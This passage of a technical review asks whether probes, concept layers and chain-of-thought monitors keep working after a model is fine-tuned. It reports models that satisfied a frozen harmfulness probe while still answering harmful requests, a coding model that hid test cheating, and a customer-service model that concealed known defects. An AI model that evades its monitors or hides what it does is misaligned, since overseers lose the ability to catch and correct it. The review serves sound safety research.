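Chopra didn't train a new autoencoder on the fine-tuned models, so the low similarities could reflect drift, loss or both. An old autoencoder can also do well overall while individual features behave differently. Tsatsos cites work by Kissane and colleagues on Mistral's seven-billion-parameter chat model. Replacing the model's activations with the base model autoencoder's reconstruction preserved 98.85% of its performance at predicting text, compared with 99.01% for an autoencoder trained on the chat model. The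 same test went poorly on an early Gemma model. Another study that Tsatsos cites found that features from the base model stay relevant in the chat model but activate in different patterns. A monitor that relies on a few features therefore needs a test of those features.

### Training a model against its probes

DeepSeek and Chopra trained their models without regard to any monitor. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, by researchers in Zurich and Tübingen, describes a harder case, in which the training objective includes a probe's score. To improve a model's behaviour, the researchers fitted a probe to detect harmful text from the model's activations, then trained the model to lower the probe's score on its own answers. They used a Mistral chat model with little safety training and a version of Llama 3 8B modified to stop refusing requests.

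One set of runs kept the probe fixed (frozen), another updated it as the model changed (updated), and a third replaced it with a newly fitted probe after every training step (retrained). The table shows how harmful the models' answers to 40 harmful requests were, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the AUC of a new probe fitted after training. Each cell gives Mistral first and Llama second.

| Probe during training | Harmfulness of answers | AUC of a new probe |
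|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.73 / 0.76 | 0.88 / 0.89 |
| Frozen | 0.61 / 0.53 | 0.88 / 0.90 |
| Updated | 0.06 / 0.22 | 0.87 / 0.90 |
| Retrained | 0.09 / 0.10 | 0.88 / 0.90 |

When the probe was frozen, the models soon stopped triggering it but went on answering many harmful requests. The probe's scores fell for both harmful and harmless text until it no longer flagged the harmful text. A new probe could still distinguish harmful text from harmless text, so this was drift. It is also an extreme version of the hospital's problem, because fewer flags looked like better behaviour.

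With an updated or retrained probe, behaviour did improve, and a new probe still worked. Training against 16 non-linear probes instead of a single linear one lowered the new probe's AUC by 0.02 to 0.04. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-14B against dishonesty probes. With a single linear probe, the model's score on an honesty benchmark rose from 0.47 to 0.63, and a new probe's AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.99 before training.

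These AUCs come from whichever layer gave the best result. In the retrained runs, some later layers became harder to read, so a monitor that relied on one of those layers would have lost more AUC than the table shows.

The researchers also tested the new probes on three other collections of text for each property. Changes in AUC from the original model ranged from −0.06 to +0.02. For lies that a model tells under pressure, the AUC was only 0.73 on the original model and about 0.7 after retraining. That signal survived but was weak to begin with, so a test of survival should report the AUC itself as well as the change.

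The researchers also fine-tuned four of their improved Llama models on 400 harmless conversations, much as a later user might. One model's harmfulness rose from 0.09 to 0.83, and the other three also lost their safety, while the standard Llama 3 8B Instruct stayed at about 0.12. As with RECAP, ordinary training quickly undid a property that a short, specialised training run had added. But this time the researchers measured only the models' answers and didn't fit new probes. Harmfulness was already readable before the probe training began, so it may well have stayed readable, but that is a guess.

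### What a refitted probe cannot show

A new probe on the Mistral models had an AUC of 0.87 or 0.88 whether the model answered most harmful requests or almost none. The AUC therefore can't show whether the model uses the information the probe detects to generate its response.

Its labelled texts also came from an existing dataset, so it mainly tested whether probes can detect harm when the model processes text written by someone else. The hospital needs to detect problems in text that its own model writes. In one example, a trained Llama model had answered a request about a bomb with a harmless dessert recipe, but the new probe still gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". This suggests that these probes, too, may respond partly to wording.

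Other work also shows that information readable from a model's activations can have little effect on its predictions. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found that a linear method could often recover a word's category from the activations of Qwen3-14B, but changing the directions it found only weakly affected the model's predictions. In two smaller Llama models, the same method found directions that revealed the category and also influenced predictions.

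Retraining can change that influence. *a necessity check for linear safety probes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos as reporting that the causal effects of individual features often changed during post-training. A refitted probe would not reveal such a change, and none of the three main studies in this section intervened on activations to look for one.

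The result of such an intervention also depends on how the features are chosen. When Tiwari and colleagues chose which features to remove only by their weight in the truth probe, 6.1% of the model's answers flipped. When they also took account of how active each feature was, 17.6% flipped. An intervention based on the probe's weights alone could therefore make a signal look less influential than it is.

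Refitting is also risky because, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a flexible enough probe can score well by exploiting noise, even if the activations don't contain the information it is meant to detect. The distillation and probe-training studies both reduced this risk by using simple linear probes and held-out test data.

Refitting a probe requires both labelled examples and the modified model's weights. The harmfulness probes in the training study needed 1,500 labelled texts, which came from a public dataset. To label invented statements in discharge summaries, a qualified person would have to check each summary against the patient's confidential records. The hospital has the modified weights but probably no labelled examples. The developer has labelled examples but would need to get the weights from the hospital, as would an outside auditor.

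## Steerling-8B: an open model with a built-in concept layer

Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model from Guide Labs, has built-in readers, unlike the probes in the last two sections, which are added from outside the model. Guide Labs released the base model's weights in February 2026. In August, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) explained how it was trained. The model expresses its final internal state partly as a sum of named concepts, so a user can see how much each concept added to the score of each word. Some of this readability comes from the architecture, which fine-tuning normally doesn't change, and some comes only from training.

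### How the concept layer works

The design adapts the concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues introduced for classifiers in 2020. Such a model estimates a set of human-readable concepts, then predicts the answer from those estimates alone. A classifier of bird photographs, for example, might estimate wing colour and beak shape and use nothing else to name the species. Training such a model requires data labelled with concepts, and no fixed list of concepts covers everything a language model has to represent.

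Guide Labs used a language model to tag passages of text, merged the tags into about 33,700 concepts, and trained a separate annotator to label some 11 billion passages with them. The concepts cover tone and subjects such as landlord-tenant relations. In a small study, people saw only the words most typical of a concept and rated how well its name fitted them. The names averaged 3.98 out of 5, versus 3.50 for names that other people had written. So the names make sense for the labelled text, but the study didn't test how the model uses them.

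Steerling is a diffusion model, which means that it fills in hidden words within a block of 64 tokens instead of always writing the next one. The concept layer would work the same way in an ordinary language model. At each position, the last transformer layer produces a vector *h*, which most models pass straight to the output layer. Steerling first splits it into three parts:

h = known + unknown + residual

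A small network takes *h* as input and gives each named concept a strength between 0 and 1. Each concept also has a learned vector, and the known part is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by its concept's strength. A second network does the same for about 101,000 unknown concepts, which have no labels and capture what the named ones miss. The residual is what remains of *h* after subtracting the known and unknown parts.

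The output layer is linear, so a word's score is the sum of the three parts' contributions, and the known and unknown contributions divide further into one number per concept. Suppose a concept for blood thinners has a strength of 0.8, and its vector would add 0.5 to the score of "warfarin" at full strength. Its contribution is then 0.4, and setting its strength to zero while holding everything else fixed lowers the score by exactly 0.4. From mid-training onward, Steerling uses only the 32 strongest known concepts and the 128 strongest unknown ones at each position, which keeps the list of contributions short enough to read.

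### A guaranteed sum without a guaranteed meaning

The three parts add up to *h* for any weights at all, because the residual is defined as the remainder. Barbiero (2026), in *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures*, diagrams the model's operations and describes Steerling as a residual model for this reason. Fine-tuning therefore can't break the sum as long as the user keeps the architecture. It can change how the total divides up. Here is an invented example for one word in a discharge summary, before and after the hospital's fine-tuning:

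| | Known | Unknown | Residual | Total score | Share from concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.8 | 86% |
| After | 0.3 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 29% |

The parts still add up exactly to the same total, but most of the score now comes from the part that nobody can interpret. Madsen and colleagues call this residual domination and say it would leave the decomposition "algebraically exact but practically vacuous".

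The residual also makes Steerling less strict than a true bottleneck. When all three parts are present, they add back up to *h*, so the output layer receives the same vector it would have received without a concept layer. A different known-concept network would split that vector differently but leave the model's output unchanged. The model therefore has to be trained to rely on the concepts for its predictions. During training, Guide Labs randomly drops part of the residual so that the model can't depend on it, and adds losses that push information into the concepts. This places Steerling somewhere between a strict bottleneck and RECAP's heads, which read the activations without constraining the computation.

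*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes an earlier, stricter version with no residual, in which only known and unknown concepts reach the output layer. Fine-tuning such a model could still shift weight from named concepts to unlabelled ones, but not to a residual. Madsen and colleagues put the residual back because the model was markedly less capable without it.

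Fine-tuning can also change what a named concept means. If the hospital trains a LoRA on the attention layers, the network that sets the concept strengths keeps its old weights but receives a different *h*, as a frozen probe would. A "dosage" concept might then stop responding to some dosages, or start responding to something else in the hospital's notes.

Madsen and colleagues call it concept leakage when a concept encodes more than its label describes, such as a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. The concept's contribution to a word's score would still be numerically correct, but the label would mislead readers. They therefore distinguish causal faithfulness, where the numbers correctly predict the effect of changing a concept, from semantic faithfulness, where the label is accurate and the concepts account for enough of the prediction. The architecture provides much of the causal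 faithfulness, but semantic faithfulness depends on training, so it is the one that fine-tuning puts at risk.

### Four metrics

Guide Labs tracks the concept layer with four numbers, all measured on the finished network or on text held out from training.

| Metric | What it measures | Better |
|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | Mismatch between the concepts the model detects in a passage and the annotator's labels | Lower |
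| Independence loss | How strongly the known and unknown parts vary together | Lower |
| Concept contribution | Share of a word's score that comes from known and unknown concepts, ignoring plus and minus signs | Higher |
| Known concept alignment | A language model's rating, from 1 to 5, of how well the words a concept's vector favours match its label | Higher |

The labels apply to whole passages, so the concept loss combines a concept's strengths at individual positions into the chance that it occurs at least once in the passage. With strengths of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2 at three positions, that chance is 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.64. The loss then compares this number with the label and averages over all concepts.

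The average is hard to interpret because nearly all of the 33,700 concepts are absent from any given passage. If a passage had ten labelled concepts, a network that ignored the text and gave every concept the same small probability would score about 0.0027. Steerling scores 0.002, but Madsen and colleagues report only three decimal places, so detection could get noticeably worse without changing the published figure. Guide Labs' release post, *Steerling-8B* (2026), gives a more informative measure for the base model, an AUC of 96.2% for detecting known concepts.

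Concept contribution includes unknown concepts as well as known (named) ones. If the score of the word in the example were made up of 0.2 from known concepts, 2.2 from unknown concepts and 0.4 from the residual, its concept contribution would still be 86%, but known concepts would account for only 7% of the score. A hospital that wants to read the concept labels should look at the known share separately.

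Known concept alignment has a different limitation. It depends only on the concept vectors and the output layer, which a LoRA on the attention layers doesn't change. The alignment score would therefore be identical before and after such fine-tuning, even if the concept strengths were no longer related to the text.

### Do the named concepts drive the output?

Soon after the release, a LessWrong post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objected that training a model's internal values to match labels could make it look interpretable without giving the labelled concepts any causal effect on its decisions. The post compared this to "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training a model on the output of the tool people use to inspect it. The worry has some basis, because in the previous section's probe-training experiments, models trained against a frozen probe learned to satisfy it while still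 answering many harmful requests.

The exact sum is only partial evidence that the model's predictions depend on its concepts, because the residual adjusts to whatever the concept networks output. Guide Labs reported better evidence from an intervention in its release post, where removing the residual entirely had only a small effect on several benchmarks. The company also reported that, on average, more than 84% of each word's score came from the concept layer. These results suggest that the predictions do depend on the concepts, though they don't separate named concepts from unknown ones.

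Steering tests the named concepts directly, by adding a concept's vector to the model's internal state as it generates text. In *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) steered the base model toward each of 100 concepts on 20 prompts. A language model rated how strongly the text expressed the concept, and the average rating rose from 0.015 to 0.783. The text's quality rating fell to 84% of its original value. In Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026), suppressing concepts and copying in the concept pattern of a refusal reduced the share of harmful answers from 80% to 29%. The company says it has "only begun to stress-test its reliability".

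These results show that steering with the concept vectors can change what the model writes, roughly in line with their labels. Monitoring depends on whether the same concepts are responsible for what the model writes without steering, which the results don't show. Neither experiment reports a comparison with randomly chosen concepts.

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) did include that comparison, in a setting close to the hospital's. The researchers gave the base model 400 short patient cases, 144 of which contained a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction, and it caught 51 of the hazards. They then took 132 hazard cases written by a physician, of which the model had caught 47 and missed 85, and changed the strengths of the 20 concepts most associated with each type of hazard.

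| Change | Missed hazards now caught | Caught hazards now missed |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard-linked concepts switched off | 17 of 85 (20%) | 25 of 47 (53%) |
| Random concepts switched off | 26 of 85 (31%) | 29 of 47 (62%) |

The first row was the best result for hazard-linked concepts among the five strengths tested, but it was statistically indistinguishable from the second. It came from switching the concepts off, although one might expect switching them on to help.

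Much of this could be noise. The model caught 36% of these 132 hazards at first. If its answers were random draws at that rate, asking again would catch 36% of the missed hazards and miss 64% of the caught ones, which is close to the second row. Basu and colleagues also picked the concepts by how their strengths differed between caught and missed cases, not by their labels, so the experiment is weak evidence that the labels are wrong. But it gives a hospital reason to doubt that editing named concepts will correct clinical errors, even before any fine-tuning.

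### What moved during Guide Labs' own training

Madsen and colleagues measured all four metrics repeatedly while training the model on 1.2 trillion tokens, with the concept losses on throughout. Concept contribution dipped slightly at first, then climbed from 0.62 to 0.85. The sum stayed exact, even when the residual supplied more than a third of the average score.

The independence loss stayed low for most of the run, then rose sharply in the final third to a peak of about 2.7, as the known and unknown parts came to carry overlapping information. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to two simultaneous changes. Early in training, they fed the output layer the correct concept labels instead of the model's own estimates, but they gradually did this less often. They also hid more and more of the input, until the model had little context. So the concept layer got worse on one measure when its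 supervision weakened, even though its losses were still on. The rise had not appeared in trials with one-billion-parameter models, which is a reason not to rely on a small model to predict how fine-tuning will affect a large one.

Steering was also unreliable late in pretraining. In a test of 72 randomly chosen concepts, about a third never became active, no matter how strongly the researchers injected their vectors. These tended to be less common. Madsen and colleagues' explanation is that the model hadn't learned to respond to injected concepts because it had never encountered them in training.

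The researchers addressed both problems in mid-training, which used a further 150 billion tokens with more maths and code. They kept the concept losses on except during four short steering phases near the start, when they replaced them with two others that taught the model to respond to injected concepts. These phases covered about 1.6 billion tokens, or 1% of the total. Ordinary training with the concept losses followed, so the metrics taken after mid-training can't show what happened while the losses were off.

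Guide Labs next instruction-tuned the model, which resembles what the hospital would do because it teaches the model to produce a particular kind of answer. Guide Labs first had its annotator label the training conversations, then applied the same concept losses as in mid-training, but only to the assistant's final reply in each conversation. It left out the steering losses.

| Metric | After pretraining | After mid-training | After instruction tuning |
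|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |
| Concept contribution (higher is better) | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Known concept alignment (higher is better) | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |
| Combined steering score (higher is better) | 1.020 | 1.148 | Not reported |

Mid-training improved or maintained every measure. Instruction tuning slightly raised the concept contribution and alignment, but it increased the independence loss by 85%, above its worst level in pretraining. (The paper calls this change a decrease, but the reported values rise, which fits its interpretation that known and unknown concepts overlap more.) Madsen and colleagues aren't sure why the loss rose, but they suggest that the concepts in an assistant's reply may differ sharply from those in the user's message. This would make them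 harder to predict than in ordinary text, where neighbouring passages tend to share a topic.

More overlap makes the known share harder to interpret, because an unlabelled concept may be contributing some of the same information as a named one, but it doesn't mean that the labels have stopped working. The missing steering score is a bigger gap, since steering was the main causal evidence for the named concepts and Guide Labs trained for it only in mid-training. The instruction-tuned version is also the one people use, as it powers the company's invitation-only research preview, according to *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026).

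This result is fairly encouraging for a developer that keeps its losses on, since three of the four metrics held up or improved through a change of task. But the result is comparable to the RECAP run that kept the heads attached, and in the hospital's situation the heads are removed.

### Fine-tuning by outsiders

Users could fine-tune Steerling from the start, but doing so with the concept losses is not easy. The early software package, Guide Labs' *Steerling*, could run the model but had no fine-tuning code, and the Guide Labs code repository still had none in June 2026. A hospital could write the losses itself from the August paper, but it would also need concept labels for its discharge notes. Guide Labs produces such labels with a separate annotator. It is simplest to train only on predicting the hidden words.

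At least one outsider has done that. In *Steerling-8B Combined LoRA*, a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face called cahlen describes training a LoRA on the attention layers with 15,000 educational texts and conversations, about 36 million tokens. The adapter has 19.4 million trainable parameters, or 0.23% of the model's size, and the only training objective listed is predicting hidden words. cahlen writes that the adapter improves the text while "fully preserving" steering and interpretability, but reports only the training loss and perplexity, a measure of how well the model predicts text. Without a steering score or any of Guide Labs' four metrics, the claim about interpretability is untested.

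No published study appears to have fine-tuned Steerling without its concept losses and then measured the concept layer. Madsen and colleagues expect their approach to offer weaker guarantees when applied in fine-tuning instead of pretraining, and they write that removing the losses lets the residual absorb the model's capacity. Dingeto's results with RECAP also suggest that the layer would weaken, but it might be more durable than RECAP's signal, which had no part in producing the output, because Steerling learned to predict words through its concepts. A short LoRA could also leave most of the layer intact by changing little.

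The hospital could get part of the answer without any labels by running the same notes through the original and fine-tuned models and comparing the known, unknown and residual shares of each word's score. Guide Labs' repository includes a notebook that calculates this split. A large shift toward the residual would be a clear warning. If the shares stayed the same, someone would still have to check whether the "dosage" concept responds to dosages, which takes notes that a person or the annotator has labelled.

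## Training a model to write more informative reasoning

Steerling's concept layer makes part of a model's internal state readable. In *Monitorability is Trainable*, Anwar and colleagues instead add a training stage that makes a model's written reasoning more informative about the output that follows it. This stage uses no labels and no monitor, so a developer could apply it to a finished model just before release.

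### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

For each prompt *x*, the model writes a group of *n* chains of thought, *z*₁ to *z*ₙ, and an output after each one. Chain *i*, which led to output *o*ᵢ, earns the reward

r_i = (1/|o_i|) · [ ln p(o_i | x, z_i) − ln( (1/n) Σ_k p(o_i | x, z_k) ) ]

Here p(o | x, z) is the probability the model itself assigns to output *o* after prompt *x* and chain *z*. The first logarithm measures how likely the output was after its own chain, and the second measures how likely it was on average across all the chains in the group. Dividing by the output's length in tokens, |o_i|, keeps outputs from scoring higher just for being long.

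Suppose the output is a single token and the model has written two chains. The token has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and 0.2 after the other, so its average probability is 0.5 and the reward is ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47. If the token is equally likely after both chains, the reward is ln 1 = 0, because the reasoning made no difference to the prediction. The reward is also 0 when the prompt alone determines the answer, as in a question about the capital of France.

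Averaged over many chains, this reward estimates the mutual information between the reasoning and the output, which is how much reading the reasoning reduces a reader's uncertainty about the output beyond what the prompt already gives away. The reward comes from an earlier paper by some of the same researchers. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, proved that monitoring reasoning can't help without this information, but that having it doesn't guarantee that monitoring will help. If Y is the property a monitor looks for, such as cheating, the information splits into two parts:

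I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X)

Only I(Y; Z | X) is useful to the monitor. Stating the names of a program's variables in the reasoning adds to the other term but reveals nothing about cheating. The same paper proves that reading the reasoning can improve an ideal monitor's accuracy by at most √(2 · I(Y; Z | X)). If the reasoning carries 0.02 nats about cheating, the improvement is at most √0.04, or 20 percentage points. Real monitors can improve by less than this limit because they misread the reasoning or misjudge the property.

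Rewarding information about the whole output is therefore an indirect way to help a monitor, but the developer doesn't have to decide in advance what to monitor. With RECAP, Dingeto had to choose 64 words before training, and the training didn't help with other words.

### Uninformative chains and private codes

Average informativeness can rise because already informative chains improve while the worst stay the same. Anwar and colleagues therefore cap the rewards within each group at the 75th percentile. In a group of eight, the top two or so chains all get the same reward, and improving them further doesn't increase it.

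A bigger worry is that the model could earn the reward with a private code, because it scores its own reasoning. For example, it might begin with "Let me think" before cheating and "Let me see" before an honest solution. The reasoning would then predict the output very well, but a human reader would learn nothing from it.

To make such codes costly, Anwar and colleagues limit how far the outputs that follow a given chain may depart from those of the original model. They measure the departure with the chi-squared divergence. For a choice between a few outputs, this is

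χ² = Σ (p_new − p_old)² / p_old

Suppose the original model cheats half the time after "Let me think". If the new model cheats 90% of the time after those words, the divergence is 0.4²/0.5 + 0.4²/0.5 = 0.64. If the original model cheated only 10% of the time and the new one always does, the divergence is 0.9²/0.1 + 0.9²/0.9 = 9. The researchers set the limit at 0.4 in their main coding runs and between 0.5 and 1 elsewhere. The weight of the penalty rises whenever the model exceeds the limit. In the 50–50 case, a perfectly reliable code would have a divergence of 1, so the constraint discourages private codes without ruling them out.

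The constraint allows the model to write chains that it used to write rarely, as long as each chain still leads to the same outputs as it would have before.

Removing the constraint was usually harmful, though the effects varied across experiments. On science questions, the model's accuracy fell from 46.6% to 27.4%, its reasoning became almost four times as long, and its monitorability score dropped below its level before this training.

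### Repairing reasoning that training had shortened

Reasoning costs money to generate, so a company may well fine-tune a model to write less of it. Anwar and colleagues reproduced this kind of fine-tuning with GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. They trained a LoRA on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with a reward of 1 for each correct answer. When all eight of the model's responses to a question were correct, they reduced the reward for responses longer than the median, by a penalty that rose to 1 for the longest.

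They then had another language model rate each chain of thought from 0 to 4 on coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning needed to reach the output) and on legibility (whether a person can follow it). The monitorability score is the geometric mean of the two ratings, so a chain rated 4 for legibility and 1 for coverage scores √(4 × 1) = 2. The table gives results on the 198 questions in GPQA-Diamond, with four chains of thought per question.

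| GPT-OSS-120B | Median reasoning length (tokens) | Average score | Average of each question's worst score | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 881 | 3.794 | 3.639 | 50.4% |
| After 200 steps of shortening | 261 | 3.480 | 3.141 | 44.3% |
| After monitorability training | 384 | 3.657 | 3.444 | 46.6% |

Shortening the reasoning lowered the score by 0.314, and monitorability training then raised it by 0.177, recovering 56.3% of the loss. Shortening had cut the reasoning from 881 tokens to 261, and monitorability training lengthened it to 384, which kept 80.2% of the token savings. The gains were about the same size when two other language models rated the same chains.

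The improvement carried over to other question sets, but it was smaller. On MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions, training recovered 42.4% of the loss and kept 82.2% of the savings. On AIME, a mathematics competition, it recovered 23.6% and kept 72.5%. One MMLU-Pro question asked which of ten statements about neural networks was true. The shortened model wrote that many were false, then picked H. After monitorability training, it judged nearly every statement before picking H.

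These changes are modest on a 4-point scale, and the score is a rating of the text, not a measure of whether a monitor catches anything. A much simpler method scored higher. Giving the shortened model a small bonus for every token of reasoning, on top of the reward for correct answers, raised its score to 3.702. But its chains then averaged 754 tokens, compared with 515 after monitorability training, so it lost more of the reduction in length. Among chains of similar length, those from the monitorability-trained model scored 3.50 and those from the shortened model 3.40. A developer who can accept longer reasoning may not need the new reward to repair this kind of damage.

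### Catching models that had learned to conceal

The other two damaged models provide a better test because a monitor had something to detect. A seven-billion-parameter Qwen model had learned to conceal that its programs cheated on the tests it was shown, and a version of GPT-OSS-120B had learned to conceal known product defects from customers. In both cases, a fixed monitor read only the reasoning. The last column multiplies the share of bad cases the monitor caught by the share of good cases it did not flag. Flagging cases by coin flip would score 0.25.

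| Model | Bad cases caught | False alarms | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding model, before | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.01 |
| Coding model, after | 37.4% | 3.9% | 0.36 |
| Customer-service model, before | 39.5% | 9.4% | 0.36 |
| Customer-service model, after | 93.1% | 0.8% | 0.92 |

Both gains are large, but the monitor still missed more than 60% of the coding model's cheating. The coding result is an average of five training runs, and the customer-service result is an average of two.

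The models also behaved differently after training. The share of programs that cheated fell from 86.3% to 26.6%, and the share that passed every test, including one the model hadn't seen, rose from 11.2% to 48.6%. The customer-service model's denials of real defects fell from 55.6% to 24.5%, though this figure varied a lot between the two runs.

Nothing in the reward favours honesty, so the model's more honest behaviour needs another explanation. Anwar and colleagues distinguish two ways for reasoning to become more informative about the output. In *revelation*, the model continues to cheat but describes what it is doing. In *replacement*, it switches to a different kind of reasoning that leads to different behaviour. To test which had happened, they gave the original concealing model the new model's reasoning and let it write the code. It solved 47.6% of the tasks this way, compared with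 12.0% using its own reasoning. The new model solved 48.2%. So the concealing model could already turn good reasoning into good code, and training had mainly made such reasoning more common. The researchers suggest that this model could more easily learn to follow clear reasoning with an honest solution than with cheating. Another model might learn to describe its cheating without cheating less.

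Replacement makes the detection figures harder to interpret, because the remaining cheating might be the kind that is easy to spot. To check this, the researchers looked only at the concealing model's usual way of cheating, writing code that recognised the test inputs and returned the expected answers. The monitor caught 1.4% of these cases before training and 42.4% after. For the customer-service model, they kept only situations in which it had lied both before and after training, and detection still rose from 38.6% to 92.6%. Revelation therefore accounts for much of the improved detection, alongside the change in behaviour.

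### Checking for padding and copied answers

Longer reasoning gives a monitor more text to examine, and Guan and colleagues found that longer chains of thought are typically more monitorable. But in the coding experiment, length explains very little of the gain from monitorability training. Anwar and colleagues trained one version only to write more reasoning. It averaged 233 tokens, against 237 for the monitorability-trained version, but the monitor caught only 3.9% of its cheating. For the customer-service model, rewarding length tripled the amount of reasoning and left detection at 38.8%.

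The model could also earn the reward by copying its output into its reasoning. A copy would help a monitor that sees only the reasoning but add nothing for one that also sees the output. After training, about 35% of the coding model's chains contained copied output. Deleting the copies lowered detection only from 37.4% to 35.6%. Detection was 27.3% in chains that had never contained a copy, compared with the original 1.4%.

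They didn't run this check on the customer-service model, because its answers are often a single word, which makes a copy hard to tell from ordinary use of "yes" or "no". This leaves some doubt about the largest detection rate in the paper. In at least seven of the ten published examples, the reasoning after training ends by stating the final answer. Copying may have made the planned answer much easier to predict, but it can't fully explain the detection rate, since the monitor also had to find evidence that the model knew about the defect.

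A separate experiment on 50 science questions measured the incentive to copy the answer. Replacing the reasoning with the answer raised the reward by less than 3%, while keeping the reasoning and adding the answer raised it by about 5%. The model therefore gains little by dropping its reasoning, though it has a slight incentive to finish with the answer.

Two results also suggest that the coding model's reasoning had more influence on what it did after training. When the researchers cut the reasoning short, the odds of a correct, cheating or failed program changed about six times as much as they had before training. A language model also classified the program as matching the plan in the reasoning 79% of the time, up from 7%.

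### Models that nobody had damaged

A developer would normally apply this training to an ordinary model, as Anwar and colleagues did with the distilled seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that Tsatsos had used to test harmfulness probes. They gave the model harmful requests, stopped its reasoning at various points, and had a monitor predict whether the eventual answer would be safe. A linear probe made the same prediction from the model's activations. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on safe answers and the accuracy on unsafe answers. Guessing scores 50%.

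| Test set | Text monitor, before | Text monitor, after | Text monitor, length reward | Probe, before | Probe, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 63.8% | 74.6% | 58.6% | 71.4% | 80.2% |
| StrongREJECT | 68.1% | 73.4% | 64.7% | 74.1% | 77.1% |
| SORRY-Bench | 64.5% | 69.8% | 61.4% | 68.5% | 73.6% |

Training on the text also made the activations easier to read and the chains slightly shorter. But truncating the reasoning didn't affect the safety of the answer any more than it had before training. The improvement seems to come largely from removing misleading statements. On HarmBench, when the model eventually gave a safe answer, its partial reasoning contained a plan to comply 69% of the time before training and 24% afterward.

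### What might happen in later training

All of these tests took place immediately after monitorability training. Anwar and colleagues write that further work must show "how well these gains survive continued training" and deliberate attempts at evasion. They are particularly concerned about models that can solve problems without writing the steps down.

There are good reasons to expect some erosion. In the compression experiment, training a small LoRA for 200 steps made reasoning less informative, although the starting model had no monitorability training. Nobody has published an experiment that trains a model for monitorability first and then trains it to shorten its reasoning. In their earlier paper, Anwar and colleagues also found that reasoning can become misleading during reinforcement learning even when the reward doesn't refer to the reasoning. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the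 Chain of Thought* explains how this can happen when training rewards safe-looking outputs. A model that learns to write such outputs may generalise the habit to its reasoning. Safe-looking reasoning also makes a safe-looking output more likely, so training reinforces it. A hospital that rewarded a model for reassuring summaries could make its reasoning misleading without looking at that reasoning.

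The nearest precedent is more encouraging. In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) first trained models to disclose when a hint in the prompt had influenced them, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. They then used reinforcement learning that rewarded the models for following misleading hints of kinds not used in the first stage. According to a summary by Siegel and Turpin, models with the earlier training almost always disclosed their shortcuts, while standard models usually exploited them undetected. The habit of disclosure survived later training, even though that training rewarded the behaviour the models had to disclose.

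But the later stage used reinforcement learning, which tends to cause less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning like the hospital's. The hospital's summaries also contain no reasoning. In the later stage, the models practiced constantly with hints, whereas the hospital's model would have no occasion to disclose anything while training on the notes.

Users could also keep using the monitorability reward while they fine-tune. In the earlier paper, adding it to the other rewards prevented misleading reasoning even when the researchers also trained the model to satisfy a monitor. Unlike RECAP's heads for invented facts, the reward requires no labelled examples, so the hospital could apply it to its own prompts. But the hospital would have to run reinforcement learning alongside its supervised training and score every output under every chain in its group. A group of 16 chains would require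 256 scores per prompt.

### A test of persistence

A test would need models whose monitorability gains are large enough for a loss to be detectable. Monitorability training raised the undamaged GPT-OSS-120B's score on GPQA-Diamond from 3.794 to only 3.844, and a later fall of that size would be hard to distinguish from noise. The coding model and the distilled DeepSeek model are better choices. Both have about seven billion parameters, so repeated runs would be affordable. Repeating the test on the customer-service version of GPT-OSS-120B could then show whether the result holds for a larger model.

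For each model, the experimenters would prepare three versions: one without monitorability training, one with it, and one trained only to write longer reasoning. They would fine-tune all three on the same data in the same order. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) would supply a fourth version, since it pursues a similar goal by training models so that information relevant to the answer passes through the reasoning. The later training should resemble what users do:

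| Later training | Why include it |
|---|---|
| Imitating clinical summaries that contain no reasoning | The hospital's case |
| Imitating another model's reasoning and answers | Replaces the model's own way of reasoning |
| Reinforcement learning on maths, rewarding only correct answers | Common, and puts no direct pressure on the reasoning |
| The same, with a penalty for length | Already known to make reasoning less informative |
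| Clinical summaries, with the monitorability reward at every tenth step | Tests whether occasional upkeep is enough |

None of these tasks involves the behaviour that the monitor looks for. *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* offers a framework for predicting which rewards will make reasoning less monitorable, so the experimenters could record its predictions beforehand and check them. When imitating summaries, the model should first write its own reasoning, and training should apply only to the summary. Otherwise the model might learn to stop reasoning, which would be worth measuring separately. Unlike the RECAP test, this one should use several learning rates and random seeds, include both LoRA and full fine-tuning, and measure the models at several points during training.

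The version without monitorability training is the most important control, because later training can change monitorability in either direction. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports gains in monitorability from ordinary reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Suppose that before fine-tuning, a monitor catches 60% of bad cases in the monitorability-trained version and 40% in the control. After fine-tuning, it catches 48% in the trained version and 44% in the control. The trained version has kept four fifths of its detection rate, but its lead has shrunk from 20 points to 4, so only a fifth of the gain has survived. The experimenters should report the lead, along with false alarms at the monitor's original settings.

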